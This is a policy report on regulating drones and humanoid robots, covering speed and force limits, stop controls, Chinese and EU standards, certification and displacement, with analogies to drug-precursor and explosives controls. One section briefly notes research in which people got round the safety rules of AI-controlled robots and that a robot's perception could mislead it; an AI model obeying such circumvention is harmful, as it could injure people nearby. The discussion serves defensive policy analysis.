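China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which apply from 1 April 2027, recommend a maximum of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half of strolling speed, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot's kinetic energy in joules is half its mass in kilograms times the square of its speed in metres per second. A 50-kilogram robot therefore has about 6 joules at the recommended maximum and 25 joules at 1 metre per second. It would have about 3,350 joules at the average speed of the robot that won a 100-metre race in 8.64 seconds this year.

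If the same robot fell and its centre of mass dropped by 0.7 metres, the fall would release about 340 joules, more than 50 times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at the recommended speed limit. Much of that energy would go into the floor, but a child underneath could be badly hurt. A speed limit therefore makes collisions milder but does not address the danger of a two-legged robot falling over.

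A maker can limit a robot's force by capping the power of each joint or by programming the joint to stop when it meets resistance. It can limit payload by using smaller motors. But a robot too weak to hurt anyone would also be too weak to carry the shopping. Under the Chinese standards, robots should have a top walking speed of at least 1 metre per second and be able to move loads of 15 kilograms or more. E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the section on movement, described these figures as minimums.

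### Stop controls and refusals

An emergency stop is simple for a factory arm, which can lock its brakes and stay in place. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a two-legged robot that loses power may topple onto the person who pressed the button. An emergency stop for these machines has to make them land, sit down or hold still under power. British rules already require a drone to be able to return safely to the ground if a system fails or it loses its connection, as Perlo and colleagues explain.

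A robot that takes spoken instructions through an AI model can also decline some of them. Refusal is the only built-in limit that can take purpose into account, since carrying a knife to the kitchen counter and carrying it towards a person involve much the same movements. But refusal is unreliable. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people got round the safety rules of AI-controlled robots, and warn that what a robot sees, as well as what it is told, could mislead it. An owner who programs a robot's movements directly, as Unitree's R1 allows to some extent, may bypass the AI model entirely.

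Engineers can back up an unreliable model with a simpler controller underneath it. One method that Perlo and colleagues mention is the *control barrier function*, a mathematical rule that keeps a machine out of unsafe states. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. If d is the distance between them in metres, a simple rule is:

approach speed ≤ a × (d − 0.5)

The constant a determines how sharply the robot slows down. If a is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away and 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and it has to stop at 0.5 metres. The AI model can request any speed, but the controller won't exceed the limit. The rule depends on measuring the distance correctly, so it fails if the cameras don't detect a toddler behind the sofa. The rule also needs exceptions, because a robot that must always keep its distance can't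 help anyone out of a chair.

A regulator should trust the simple limits most. Refusal can reduce casual misuse, but a maker shouldn't be allowed to substitute it for limits on speed and force.

### The law in December 2026

| Rules | Status | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU drone class marks | In force | Weight, speed, height, collision energy, airspace warnings |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Physical safety of machines, including emergency stops and behaviour that changes with learning |
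| ISO robot standards | Voluntary; new editions in 2025 | Industrial and service robots; a standard for robots that balance actively is a separate project |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Published; apply from 1 April 2027 | Movement, perception, planning, handling objects, simulated testing |
| China's nine mandatory humanoid standards | Proposals open for comment until 9 December 2026 | Ethics, electrical and mechanical safety, data and other subjects |

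Under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Outside testers must assess the riskiest categories, which include machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

These rules fit a robot lawnmower better than a humanoid sold to do whatever its owner asks. Perlo and colleagues also find the duty to allow correction unclear. It could mean stepping in while the robot is moving or updating its software later, and the monitoring could be done by users, the government or a private body. The regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, whereas the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. The regulation doesn't cover drones. It also leaves most household electrical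 appliances to other product laws, so makers and regulators may disagree about which rules apply to a home humanoid.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes voluntary standards that regulators and buyers often rely on. Its 2025 standard for industrial robots covers risk assessment and stopping functions, and its 2025 standard for service robots emphasises reliable sensors and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor. Neither was written mainly for machines that fall over when they lose power. In 2025, an ISO working group began a separate standard, 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, including those with legs. Its scope is industrial robots, so it would not directly cover a humanoid robot used at home.

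China is moving fastest on humanoids. In August 2026 its industry ministry, MIIT, proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, including rules for giving each robot a unique identifier, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry invited comments on plans to write nine mandatory standards (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). Binding requirements are therefore still some way off.

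The ethics standard has had the most attention. According to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), it would require robots to:

- remind people that they are robots for as long as they are switched on;
- have a one-touch control that turns off their emotional mode;
- get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact;
- protect privacy automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data and delete stored data on time;
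- carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

The draft standard would also ban designs that encourage users to become emotionally dependent, and require a robot's data to be permanently destroyed when its owner scraps it. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that UBTECH, Unitree and AGIBOT are helping to draft the standard. These companies know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in requirements their own robots can already meet.

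Most of these requirements protect the user from the robot or its maker. The privacy rules would address the kind of data collection researchers found in Unitree's G1, provided someone outside the company checks. The announced content offers little against deliberate misuse by the owner beyond the unique code, which would help investigators trace a robot afterwards. The other planned standards, on mechanical safety, cryptography and data recording, may do more about accidents and takeovers.

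### Certifying a model before sale

Perlo and colleagues want governments to go beyond voluntary standards. They propose that national bodies require embodied AI systems to pass safety evaluations and be certified for public use. Each system would have a "model card", a document describing how its developers trained it and on what kinds of data. The evaluations could test whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to real rooms, whether the machine stays within the conditions it was designed for, how well it resists hacking and attempts to get round its safety rules, and how durable its hardware is.

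Governments couldn't run such a scheme today. Nobody has settled which regulator would be in charge. Perlo and colleagues say that few suitable tests exist, and that it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that check materials and locks to judge an AI system. They regard Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a useful precedent, because it makes a company legally responsible while a car is driving itself. But cars mostly stay on roads, which makes them much easier to test than a robot that can go anywhere in a house.

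Testing every humanoid model would be far less work than vetting every buyer. MIIT counted more than 400 Chinese models by July 2026, over half of the world total, so there are probably hundreds worldwide. But certification would cost small makers more per robot. If it cost a hypothetical $200,000, a company that sold 5,000 robots would pay $40 for each, while one that sold 50 would pay $4,000 for each. A regulator could start with robots intended for homes and public places and leave research models until later.

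Software updates are a harder problem. Requiring a new certificate for every update would delay urgent security fixes, but requiring none would soon leave the certificate out of date. One compromise would be to certify the simple controller that enforces speed, force and stopping limits, and to retest it whenever it changes. The maker could then update the AI model more freely, as long as each version passed a standard set of automated tests. This would work only if model updates couldn't alter the controller.

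Certification would be most effective against accidents and security flaws. It wouldn't stop an owner from using a safe robot to spy on a neighbour.

### Removal and upkeep

A built-in limit applies to every unit of a model, including units resold privately, and the maker can improve it after the sale. It prevents less harm when someone wants to remove it. Careless owners rarely do, so limits on speed and height should work well against accidents. Smugglers have a reason to remove a limit, or to buy or build a machine without one. A hacker who takes over a robot might switch off limits in its ordinary software, which is another reason to keep the safety controller separate.

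Removing a software limit is also easier to copy than most chemical work, because once one person has done it, others may be able to follow the same steps. The maker can close the gap on every connected machine with an update, but owners may keep their machines offline to avoid it. Some people, including researchers, farmers and rescue services, have good reasons to lift a limit. Makers could serve them with a system like DJI's old yellow zones, in which a verified user unlocks a function and the maker keeps a record. China's activation lock already ties a drone's basic use to a verified owner, so adding further permissions there would be a small step.

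The long-term weakness of built-in limits is that they need upkeep. A no-fly map goes out of date as authorities change restricted areas, and a robot's safety rules may need fixing as researchers find flaws. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to provide security updates, generally for at least five years. But a robot or drone may last longer, and the requirement is of little use if the maker goes bankrupt. If a country bans a maker's imports, the maker may also have less reason to look after the machines it has already sold there.

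Regulators could reduce this dependence on the maker. A drone that loads its map directly from the aviation authority can keep the map current after its maker closes, and DJI's switch to FAA data is a step in that direction. The law could also require a company to deposit the means of updating its machines with a third party, which would take over the updates if the company closed. The third party would need strong security, since anyone who broke into its systems could reach every machine it could update.

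Physical limits need the least upkeep. A drone whose motors are too weak to lift a kilogram still cannot lift one after its maker goes out of business. Regulators should therefore ask manufacturers to build the most important limits on strength, speed or payload into the hardware, and to use software for limits that have to change.

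## Switching to substitutes, imports and home-built machines

Someone who can't remove a built-in limit may be able to buy or build a machine without one. This is an example of *displacement*, in which misusers respond to a control by switching to another product, place, supplier or method. A control can still be useful despite displacement, because the alternative may be slower, more expensive or less harmful. But a regulator who ignores the misuse that moved elsewhere will overrate the control.

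### How bombers and drug makers adapted

In Northern Ireland, the authorities controlled explosive ingredients one at a time in response to particular events. The National Academies committee concluded that this let the Provisional IRA, the largest republican paramilitary group, change its tactics and keep causing the same amount of damage. It therefore advised governments to control several chemicals together. It also warned that terrorists who lost access to explosives could turn to knives, guns or vehicles, as attackers in Europe and the United States already had.

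Czech methamphetamine producers changed suppliers after Czechia tightened its rules on cold medicines. *The relationship between the regulation of licit medications containing pseudoephedrine* (Petruzelka, 2020) describes how pharmacies gradually sold fewer packs while smugglers brought in more from neighbouring countries with looser rules. Large laboratories appeared, organised crime groups became more involved, and some production moved abroad. When the neighbours tightened their own rules, more supplies came from outside Europe. Giommoni and colleagues report that neither arrests nor hospital admissions for poisoning changed in Czechia. Petruzelka's case study relies on published data and can't separate the effects of the rules from other causes, so the large laboratories might have appeared anyway.

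Something similar probably happened between American states. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found evidence in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* that producers in states with shop rules got their ingredients from neighbouring states without such rules.

Producers can also change their methods. After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, less potent types of methamphetamine appeared in the United States. James Cunningham's team argued in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (2013) that a sizeable part of the American supply had probably become less harmful as a result. A control can therefore do some good even if the supply recovers.

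Worldwide seizures of methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85% and the number of laboratories that police dismantled fell by 94%, according to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* by UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office. UNODC attributes this partly to laboratories growing larger and moving to countries with weaker controls. Some countries have also narrowed their definition of a laboratory, so the real fall in laboratories dismantled is probably smaller than 94%.

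Users seem to have switched less than producers. Giommoni and colleagues found no evidence that users switched to other drugs, although the study of the 1995 supplier closure found more marijuana arrests and slightly more alcohol-related hospital admissions in California.

### How much Mexican imports cancelled

Displacement is hard to measure because researchers must estimate what would have happened if misusers had had no alternatives. *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023) did this for the American laws of 2004 to 2006. It compared regions and found that the laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the country. It then built a model of the market from data on seizures and prices.

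The model suggests that the laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Suppliers responded by bringing in more from Mexico. Near the Mexican border, imports grew from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85%. In the areas farthest from the border, they grew from about 40% to between 60% and 75%. These extra imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the laws' effect on the price:

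actual price rise = price rise without extra imports × (1 − share cancelled)

Suppose that the price would have doubled from $100 to $200 without the extra imports, a rise of 100%.

- If imports cancelled 83% of the rise: 100% × 0.17 = 17%, for a price of $117
- If imports cancelled 62% of the rise: 100% × 0.38 = 38%, for a price of $138

The doubling is only an illustration. Most of Freylejer and Orr's estimates imply that the price would have more than doubled without the extra imports. Near the border, where imports cancelled the most, their estimate of 30 to 35% implies that the price would otherwise have roughly tripled. These figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe what the US price would have been without the extra Mexican supply.

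With drones and humanoids, the United States has done the opposite, blocking new foreign models without restricting domestic production. The effect on misuse will depend on the price and quality of what people can still get, including American models, older foreign models and machines they build themselves.

### Why some shortages lasted longer

According to Giommoni and colleagues, controls typically disrupted the methamphetamine market for between four months and two years, and the heroin and cocaine markets often for longer. They attribute the difference to how easily producers can adapt. Methamphetamine producers can use other ingredients or methods and move to another country, while heroin and cocaine producers have fewer chemicals to choose from and can't easily move their production.

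This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The cocaine market recovered within one or two years of the 1989 law, about as fast as a typical methamphetamine market. The much longer cocaine shortage came after the 2006 rule, whose effect is disputed. Some effects on methamphetamine also lasted more than two years. For example, treatment admissions in California stayed lower for four years after a 1997 rule.

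There is more agreement that controls on methamphetamine weaken over time. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2025) reviewed the studies by James Cunningham's team and later work, and concluded that the controls became less effective in the long run as illegal producers adjusted.

### New chemicals that fall outside the lists

A *designer precursor* is a chemical that criminals developed to avoid controls on a closely related precursor. Designer precursors first appeared around 2010 and have no known legitimate use outside research. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), by 2023 they made up about 90% of the key precursors (those that contain the core of the drug's molecule) that authorities seized in the EU.

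In late 2013, the EU listed the first designer substitute for one amphetamine ingredient, and seizures of that substitute dropped sharply. A second became common in 2018. Criminals expected the EU to list that one too and quickly moved to a third. The EU listed the second and third in 2020 and added further substitutes in 2022 and 2023.

Total seizures suggest that listing brings only brief relief. Authorities in the EU seized 53 tonnes of designer precursors in 2013, 12 tonnes in 2014 and 7 tonnes in 2015, but 70 tonnes in 2018 and 131 tonnes in 2023. Listing may not explain the early fall, because seizures of traditional precursors fell even faster in 2014, from 37 tonnes to 3.

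The Commission admits that listing a chemical can easily take a year. It has to consult experts, the public and trading partners, and then the European Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object. National authorities could in theory act against suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals in the meantime, but few countries have passed the necessary rules.

Controls under the latest listing were set to apply more than 17 months after national experts discussed it. At one member state's request, the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) assessed nine chemicals used to make amphetamine and synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants. National experts discussed the listing on 2 and 3 April 2025, and the Commission adopted it on 9 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 273/2004* (2026). According to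 EUDA (2026), the final text, Regulation 2026/314, appeared in late April and applies the controls from 18 September 2026.

Four of those months were a deliberate delay to give companies time to get licences. Four of the nine chemicals are not designer precursors in the strict sense, because they have actual or possible uses in making medicines, including an antidepressant and a muscle relaxant. Faster listing would have left lawful users of these chemicals less time to prepare.

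On 3 December 2025 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the two existing regulations on drug precursors. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the treatment of designer precursors in several ways:

- It would ban them by default. Researchers could use small quantities after notifying the authorities, and anyone with another legitimate use would need a licence.
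- The Commission could list a whole group of related chemicals at once.
- In urgent cases, a listing could take effect before the two-month objection period ended.
- EUDA would run a database of listed and unlisted precursors, partly to help sellers recognise suspicious orders.

The Commission expects this approach to cover roughly 100 to 200 designer precursors. It rejected a wider version covering 300 to 400 because enforcement would cost more and some member states doubted they could cope.

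There is little evidence yet on how well group listing works. The United States listed fentanyl-related drugs as a class in February 2018, and China followed in April 2019. The US Department of Justice testified that the American listing significantly slowed the arrival of new variants. However, these listings covered finished drugs, not precursors, and fewer new variants don't necessarily mean less fentanyl.

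The proposal was not yet law in June, according to Bąkowski (2026), *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a European Parliament briefing. Two parliamentary committees backed draft rules in November, but Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a final text. The rules would apply three years after that, partly because the Commission needs time to build the computer system they depend on. If the law passed in 2027, the quicker procedure would start in about 2030.

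### Kits, parts and home-built drones

A gap in a legal definition can let shops sell a risky product in pieces. American exploding-target kits, for example, contain separate ingredients with instructions. Federal explosives law doesn't cover the ingredients while they are separate, and it regulates trade in explosives, not mixing by customers. The National Academies committee found that Congress had given no federal agency explicit authority over sales of these kits, although some states had their own rules. Bombers had already used the kits in attacks in New York and New Jersey. The committee recommended that federal, state and local authorities work with industry to make oversight consistent.

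A drone law could leave the same gap if its duties applied only to finished aircraft. A shop could then sell a box containing every part of a drone without checking or recording anything. Legislators can avoid this by treating a complete kit as a drone. Honest customers would lose little, because they would have the same duties as anyone else who buys a drone.

Separate parts are harder to regulate. The EU faced a similar question when it considered binding rules for the equipment that drug laboratories use. In a survey of 28 national authorities, 13 called the lack of such rules a major gap, but the Commission rejected the idea as disproportionate. Controls would have raised the authorities' costs by an estimated 35% to 70%, while equipment featured in no more than 1% of the incidents that countries reported to the UN. That 1% may understate the problem, because countries that don't control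 equipment have less reason to record it. But the cost argument applies strongly to drone motors and batteries, since repair shops, model-makers and manufacturers of many other products buy them too.

Building a drone takes time and some skill, so the careless hobbyists who probably made up most of the World Cup offenders are unlikely to build one just to avoid a rule. A smuggler with a paying customer might build one or pay somebody else to, and one capable builder could supply many smugglers. Strict controls on ready-made drones could therefore have a result like the one in Czechia, with fewer casual offenders and a more organised supply for the rest.

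Putting legal duties on the person who flies the drone avoids part of this problem. If every operator has to register and every drone has to broadcast its identity, a home-built drone that doesn't broadcast is illegal no matter who sold the parts. The police still have to find it, and they can't trace it through a manufacturer's serial number.

### Older machines and imports

Rules for new machines leave the old ones in use and may make them more attractive. The American import bans, for instance, don't affect existing drones or already approved models.

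Old drones could remain available for a long time. If a fifth of the remaining drones broke or went missing each year, the roughly 800,000 on the US register would fall to about 262,000 after five years and 86,000 after ten. The stock left after ten years would still be more than 50 times the roughly 1,600 drones the FBI detected around the World Cup venues.

China's deadlines for registering older drones work only for owners willing to come forward. The drones that stay unregistered probably include those whose owners most want to hide them from the police.

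Buyers can also look abroad. The Czech case suggests that where borders are open, how well one country's rules work depends heavily on its neighbours' rules. Of the key precursors that authorities seized in the EU in 2023, 40% were seized at the border of a country other than their destination, and the Commission thinks traffickers choose the weakest point of entry. The EU's drone class marks reduce this problem for new drones because every member state uses the same ones. Beijing lacks this protection because shops elsewhere in China can still sell drones.

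Border checks work better for large machines than for small ones. Customs officers are unlikely to overlook a humanoid that weighs as much as a person, but a 135-gram camera drone fits in a small parcel.

### Robot software that anyone can download

Hobbyists, universities and companies publish software that flies drones, and some now also publish AI models that let robots carry out tasks. Open publication lets researchers find flaws and small companies build new products. It also weakens any control that works through the maker's software, because an owner may be able to install a version without the limits. The publisher can't recall downloaded copies, and customs officers can't stop them at a border.

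Precursor regulators have long faced a similar difficulty because, as the National Academies committee noted, information about home-made explosives is easy to find online. Governments can't take that information back, but they can make the ingredients harder to get. The equivalent for robots is to build the most important limits into the hardware, where downloaded software can't change them.

A list of banned AI models could be evaded in the same way as a list of banned chemicals. Somebody could alter a published model slightly and release it under another name, much as drug makers "tweak some molecules", in the European Commission's phrase. Listing models by group would make that harder, but it would burden lawful users far more than listing chemicals by group does. Designer precursors have almost no lawful users, so banning them by default harms few people, whereas open robot software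 has many, including students, researchers and people who repair machines that the maker no longer supports.

### Rules that lag behind the machines

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that the greatest danger from embodied AI is that it will spread faster than governments can observe and respond to its effects. Liu divides the delay into an *observational lag* before authorities see what is happening, an *institutional lag* before they act, and a *distributive lag* before help reaches the people who lose out. Liu writes mainly about jobs, so the distributive lag has little to do with misuse, but the other two lags apply directly to people switching to substitutes, imports and home-built machines.

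Liu proposes measuring institutional lag from when the authorities verify a signal until they take a substantive step, such as changing an enforceable duty. Public statements and early consultations don't count. By that standard, the EU's lag for the nine chemicals it listed in 2026 was more than 17 months, even counting only from when the experts met. Drone and robot regulators could publish the same measure for each new way around their rules.

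The observational lag is the bigger worry for home-built drones. They don't appear in shops' sales records, and many may not broadcast an identity signal. Liu warns that governments may respond quickly to the machines they can see while their reporting covers only a small share of the total. If misusers switch from shop-bought drones to home-built ones, official figures could improve while the problem stays the same. Police could check for this by recording whether each drone they seize was bought from a shop, bought second-hand or built at home.

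Liu also points out that software updates can spread new abilities to machines already in place, whereas the machines themselves spread more slowly because they need money, safety certification and maintenance. A regulator therefore has more time to write rules for robot bodies than for the software that runs them. However, Liu concedes that the rapid spread of embodied AI across the economy is possible but not established.

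Broad definitions can reduce the lag. The American robot ban doesn't name models, so it will apply to a humanoid that a foreign company designs next year. But it may also cover robot vacuum cleaners. The EU faced the same choice with designer precursors and chose a narrower definition.

### When switching is hard

Experience with chemicals suggests that misusers switch less when they have few alternatives, or when the alternatives are more trouble than the misuse is worth. The table applies this to machines as of late 2026.

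| Condition that makes displacement weak | Drones | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Few other products do the same job | No, since many models and home-built drones do | Few other robots do, but a drone, a car or a person often could |
| People can't easily make one at home | No, a skilled hobbyist can | Yes |
| Nearby places have similar rules | Yes for new drones in the EU; no around Beijing | Mostly no, though few countries have strict rules to avoid |
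| Few older machines are in private hands | No | Yes |
| Misusers won't go to much trouble | Yes for careless hobbyists; no for smugglers | Too few cases to tell |

Drones resemble methamphetamine more than heroin because their suppliers can adapt easily. Controls that work well against casual users will do much less against people with money at stake, such as smugglers. A regulator should judge a control's effect on smugglers by how much it raises the cost of a smuggling flight, not by how many shop-bought drones disappear. Freylejer and Orr similarly judged precursor controls by the price of methamphetamine.

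Humanoids meet more of the conditions. Two companies shipped most of them in 2025, few private owners have one to resell, and very few people could build one, so a control on humanoids would be hard to avoid by getting a different humanoid. But somebody who wants to injure a person or break into a house has cheaper and simpler means, as the National Academies committee observed of terrorists without explosives. A strict rule might therefore prevent nearly all crimes committed with humanoids without much reducing the total number of crimes.

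This could change within a few years. Prices are falling, and any robot that reaches a private home could later be resold. A government that wants every privately owned humanoid to have a safety controller its owner can't remove will find it much easier to require one now than after hundreds of thousands of households have bought robots without one.

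## The burdens, and how to weigh them against the benefit

A control burdens honest buyers even if misusers have already switched to something else. Controls on precursor chemicals burden patients, farmers, shops, manufacturers and officials, and researchers have quantified part of that burden.

### What the pharmacy rules cost patients

One burden of the U.S. rules on pseudoephedrine is the time they take from buyers. In 2012, pharmacies in 17 states were making about 32 million sales a year through the tracking system NPLEx. If each ID check and record takes three minutes and an hour of people's time is worth $20, the delay costs about $32 million a year, or less than $2 million per state. Both assumptions are rough, but a delay too short to bother most buyers clearly adds up over millions of sales.

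Some customers leave without the medicine. Freeman and colleagues report that NPLEx usually blocked 3.4% to 4% of attempted purchases a year. The share was 5% in 2015, probably because a few states had lowered their limits. Yearly limits are hardest on people with constant allergies. Kentucky allows 24 grams a year without a prescription, which lasts 100 days at the maximum dose.

Other patients bought the phenylephrine remedies that replaced pseudoephedrine on the open shelves. For 17 years, until government advisers judged oral phenylephrine ineffective, people who wanted to avoid the pharmacy counter paid for a decongestant that did not relieve their congestion. Counting only waiting time and doctors' bills would leave out this loss.

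### The $59 million estimate for Oklahoma

A prescription rule costs patients far more than an ID check, because some of them have to see a doctor. *Research Refutes Rx-Only Pseudoephedrine Requirements*, an article in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, puts the cost to Oklahoma at $59 million a year. The figure comes from a study by the economist Alex Brill. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA), which represents American makers of non-prescription medicines, funded the study with a grant.

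CHPA had an interest in the result because its members sell pseudoephedrine and it funds NPLEx, the main alternative to a prescription rule. It also spent an average of about $1.4 million a year on lobbying between 2010 and 2015. Freeman and colleagues found little explanation of how Brill had calculated the figures and advised policymakers to examine them carefully before relying on them.

The $59 million may not be a figure for Oklahoma. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association's *CHPA Statement on PSE Economic Study By AEI Fellow Alex Brill* (2013) describes it as the cost of extra doctors' visits in the first year of a prescription policy, and doesn't mention the state. The cost is about $15 a person if it covers only Oklahoma, but less than 20 cents a person if it covers the whole country.

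Estimates for other states give some idea of what is plausible. Consumer Healthcare Products Association's *CHPA Responds To Prescription Requirement Cost Implications* (2014) summarises a Tennessee study, also funded by CHPA, that predicted 497,000 extra doctor visits. For Indiana, Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research estimated costs of $16 million to $61 million for households and roughly $10 million to $27 million for businesses, from staff missing work.

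| State | Estimated cost a year | Cost per resident | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | $59 million | About $15 | Brill, paid by CHPA |
| Tennessee | $44 million, for doctors' visits alone | About $7 | An economist with a CHPA grant |
| Indiana | About $26 million to over $90 million | About $4 to $14 | A university research centre |

The centre's commentary on Indiana ends with a figure of more than $90 million, the top of its range. In 2016 the Center for Business and Economic Research put the cost at just over $60 million and expected the working poor to bear most of it. Brill's estimate also changed. According to The Missouri Times' *New study says Rx-only laws fail to address meth supply and demand*, a later Brill study put the first-year cost at $130 million, including $40 million paid directly by consumers.

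All these estimates depend heavily on how many people would visit a doctor and how many would buy something else. If most chose something else, the medical bill would be small, but more people would end up with phenylephrine. Insurers would also pay a share. Senator Brinkley, who was promoting a bill that avoided a prescription requirement, put their extra costs at $28 million in an Oklahoma Senate press release.

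The pharmacists and doctors who would carry out a prescription rule were less hostile to it than the industry was. In surveys that Freeman and colleagues describe, 56% of 431 Kentucky pharmacists supported such a rule. Among 243 Kentucky doctors, 41% were in favour and 40% against.

### What shops, makers and officials pay

The European Commission's 2025 impact assessment on drug precursors gives the clearest account of what it costs to run a wholesale control. The table shows what companies and public authorities spend each year under the existing rules.

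| Duty | Companies (€ million) | Authorities (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' declarations of how they will use a chemical | 22.5 | None |
| Import and export authorisations | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Annual reports | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Renewing licences and registrations | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 32.3 | 10.8 |

The total cost is about €43 million a year, excluding police work. That is small for a system that covers 10.6 million tonnes of lawful chemicals, at roughly €4 a tonne. More than half of it goes on customer declarations, which are the most expensive part of the system and one of the easiest to cheat, because companies check them on paper and, according to the Commission, have no adequate way to tell whether they are true. About 3,500 companies do these checks, at an average cost of about €6,400 each.

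About 4,000 companies held a licence or registration in 2023, and 92% of them were small or medium-sized. In an earlier survey, 29 of 81 companies said the rules imposed unnecessary burdens, and another 29 found the burdens acceptable. Smaller firms were more content than large ones. In a later consultation, 28 of 46 respondents thought the burden was heavier for small firms. There is less evidence on explosives because few companies answered the survey for the Commission's 2018 assessment.

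Vetting British applicants for explosives precursors took roughly three weeks of one person's time a year, so licensing can look like very little work to a government office. The burden fell instead on people who gave up a hobby and shops that stopped selling the chemicals, and neither loss appears in a budget.

American states get NPLEx for free. That suits state governments, but it also makes the register depend on an industry that would prefer to avoid stricter controls.

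### More thefts after the American shop rules

The shop rules may also have harmed people who never buy cold medicine, since d'Este found that thefts, burglaries and aggravated assaults rose by about 3% after the state laws. The proposed explanation is that people who had made the drug at home began stealing to buy it from dealers.

This could happen even if the street price stayed the same, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found it did. Someone who had made methamphetamine at home and paid only for the ingredients now had to pay the full street price. The assaults are harder to explain this way, although more contact with dealers might lead to more violence.

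The 3.7% rise in thefts that d'Este estimated is plausible. The FBI counted nearly 7 million thefts in the United States in 2004, so the rise would add about 257,000. Yearly laboratory incidents fell by about 14,700 between 2004 and 2006, according to the DEA figures that Freeman and colleagues reproduce. That is about 17 extra thefts for each laboratory that disappeared from the count, which isn't many if each one had supplied several heavy users.

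The result is still tentative. Most of the state laws started between 2004 and 2006, and the federal law followed in 2006, so researchers had only a short period in which to compare states with and without rules. A 3% rise is also small enough that a change in policing or the local economy could have caused it. If the explanation is right, crime should have risen most where small laboratories had been most common. A regulator should treat the increase as a likely burden of uncertain size.

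Another burden may be organised crime, which became more involved in the Czech methamphetamine market after precursor rules there tightened. According to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a time-series study of Czechia, such groups place significant burdens on society in many areas, at home and abroad.

If a drone rule had a similar effect on smuggling, prisons might see fewer flights with heavier loads, and counting only the flights would make the rule look successful.

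### Ban, licence or register

To compare these costs with the benefits, the committee that advised the US government on explosives ranked a ban, a licence and a register for private buyers on each benefit and cost in the National Academies' *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018). The main rankings were as follows, with 1 the best and 3 the worst.

| Measure | Ban | Licence | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
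| Keeping chemicals from malicious buyers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tracking and linking suspicious purchases | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Public sense of security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of running the system | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cost to the police | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time taken at the till | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lost sales and lost use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of personal freedom | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Unlike a register or a ban, a licence also gives an early warning when vetting turns up a problem. A licence beats a register on every benefit where they differ, but it costs the most to run of the three. A ban is cheap for the government because it stops lawful private sales altogether, and the burden falls on would-be buyers. None of the three is at least as good as the others on every measure. The National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018) accordingly reports that the committee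 "could not identify a dominant option".

The rankings are judgements, some based on thin assumptions. The committee ranked the register last on police costs because it would involve the most sales, assuming that fraud was equally likely at each one. The committee also couldn't say whether first place was much better than second, so the option with the lowest total rank isn't necessarily the best.

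The committee found several risks too uncertain to rank, though it thought displacement might be worst under a ban and evasion worst under a register. It also worried that shops might apply a rule too broadly. Under a register, a customer would sign unnecessarily, but under a ban on private sales, a shop might refuse to sell a business something it is entitled to buy.

### Break-even analysis

Governments would like to compare a rule's costs and benefits in money. They can usually estimate the costs, but few can say how many attacks a rule will prevent. The UK government's *Explosive Precursors IA*, an impact assessment of restrictions on explosives precursors, did not quantify the benefits because the cost and probability of an attack were so hard to estimate. *Break-even analysis* avoids this problem by calculating how much harm a rule must prevent to be worth its cost.

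The best worked example is the Department of Homeland Security's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), a proposal to register buyers and sellers of the fertiliser, screen them against a terrorist watch list and check buyers at each sale. The department used the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, as its measure of harm. It valued each death avoided at $6 million, meaning that a person would pay $6 to reduce their risk of death by one in a million. At that value the deaths come to about $1 billion, and rebuilding and other direct costs bring the total to $1.35 billion.

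$1.35 billion ÷ $95.5 million a year = 14.1 years

The rule would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 14 years. The department's cost estimates ranged from $43 million to $148 million a year. To break even, the rule would have to prevent one attack every 31 years at the lowest estimate, or one every 9 years at the highest.

Whether 14 years is reassuring depends on how often such attacks would otherwise happen. The department wrote its analysis 16 years after the Oklahoma City bombing, and in 2018 the National Academies committee noted that the United States had not had a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s. If attacks are that rare, the rule would have to stop nearly every one to break even.

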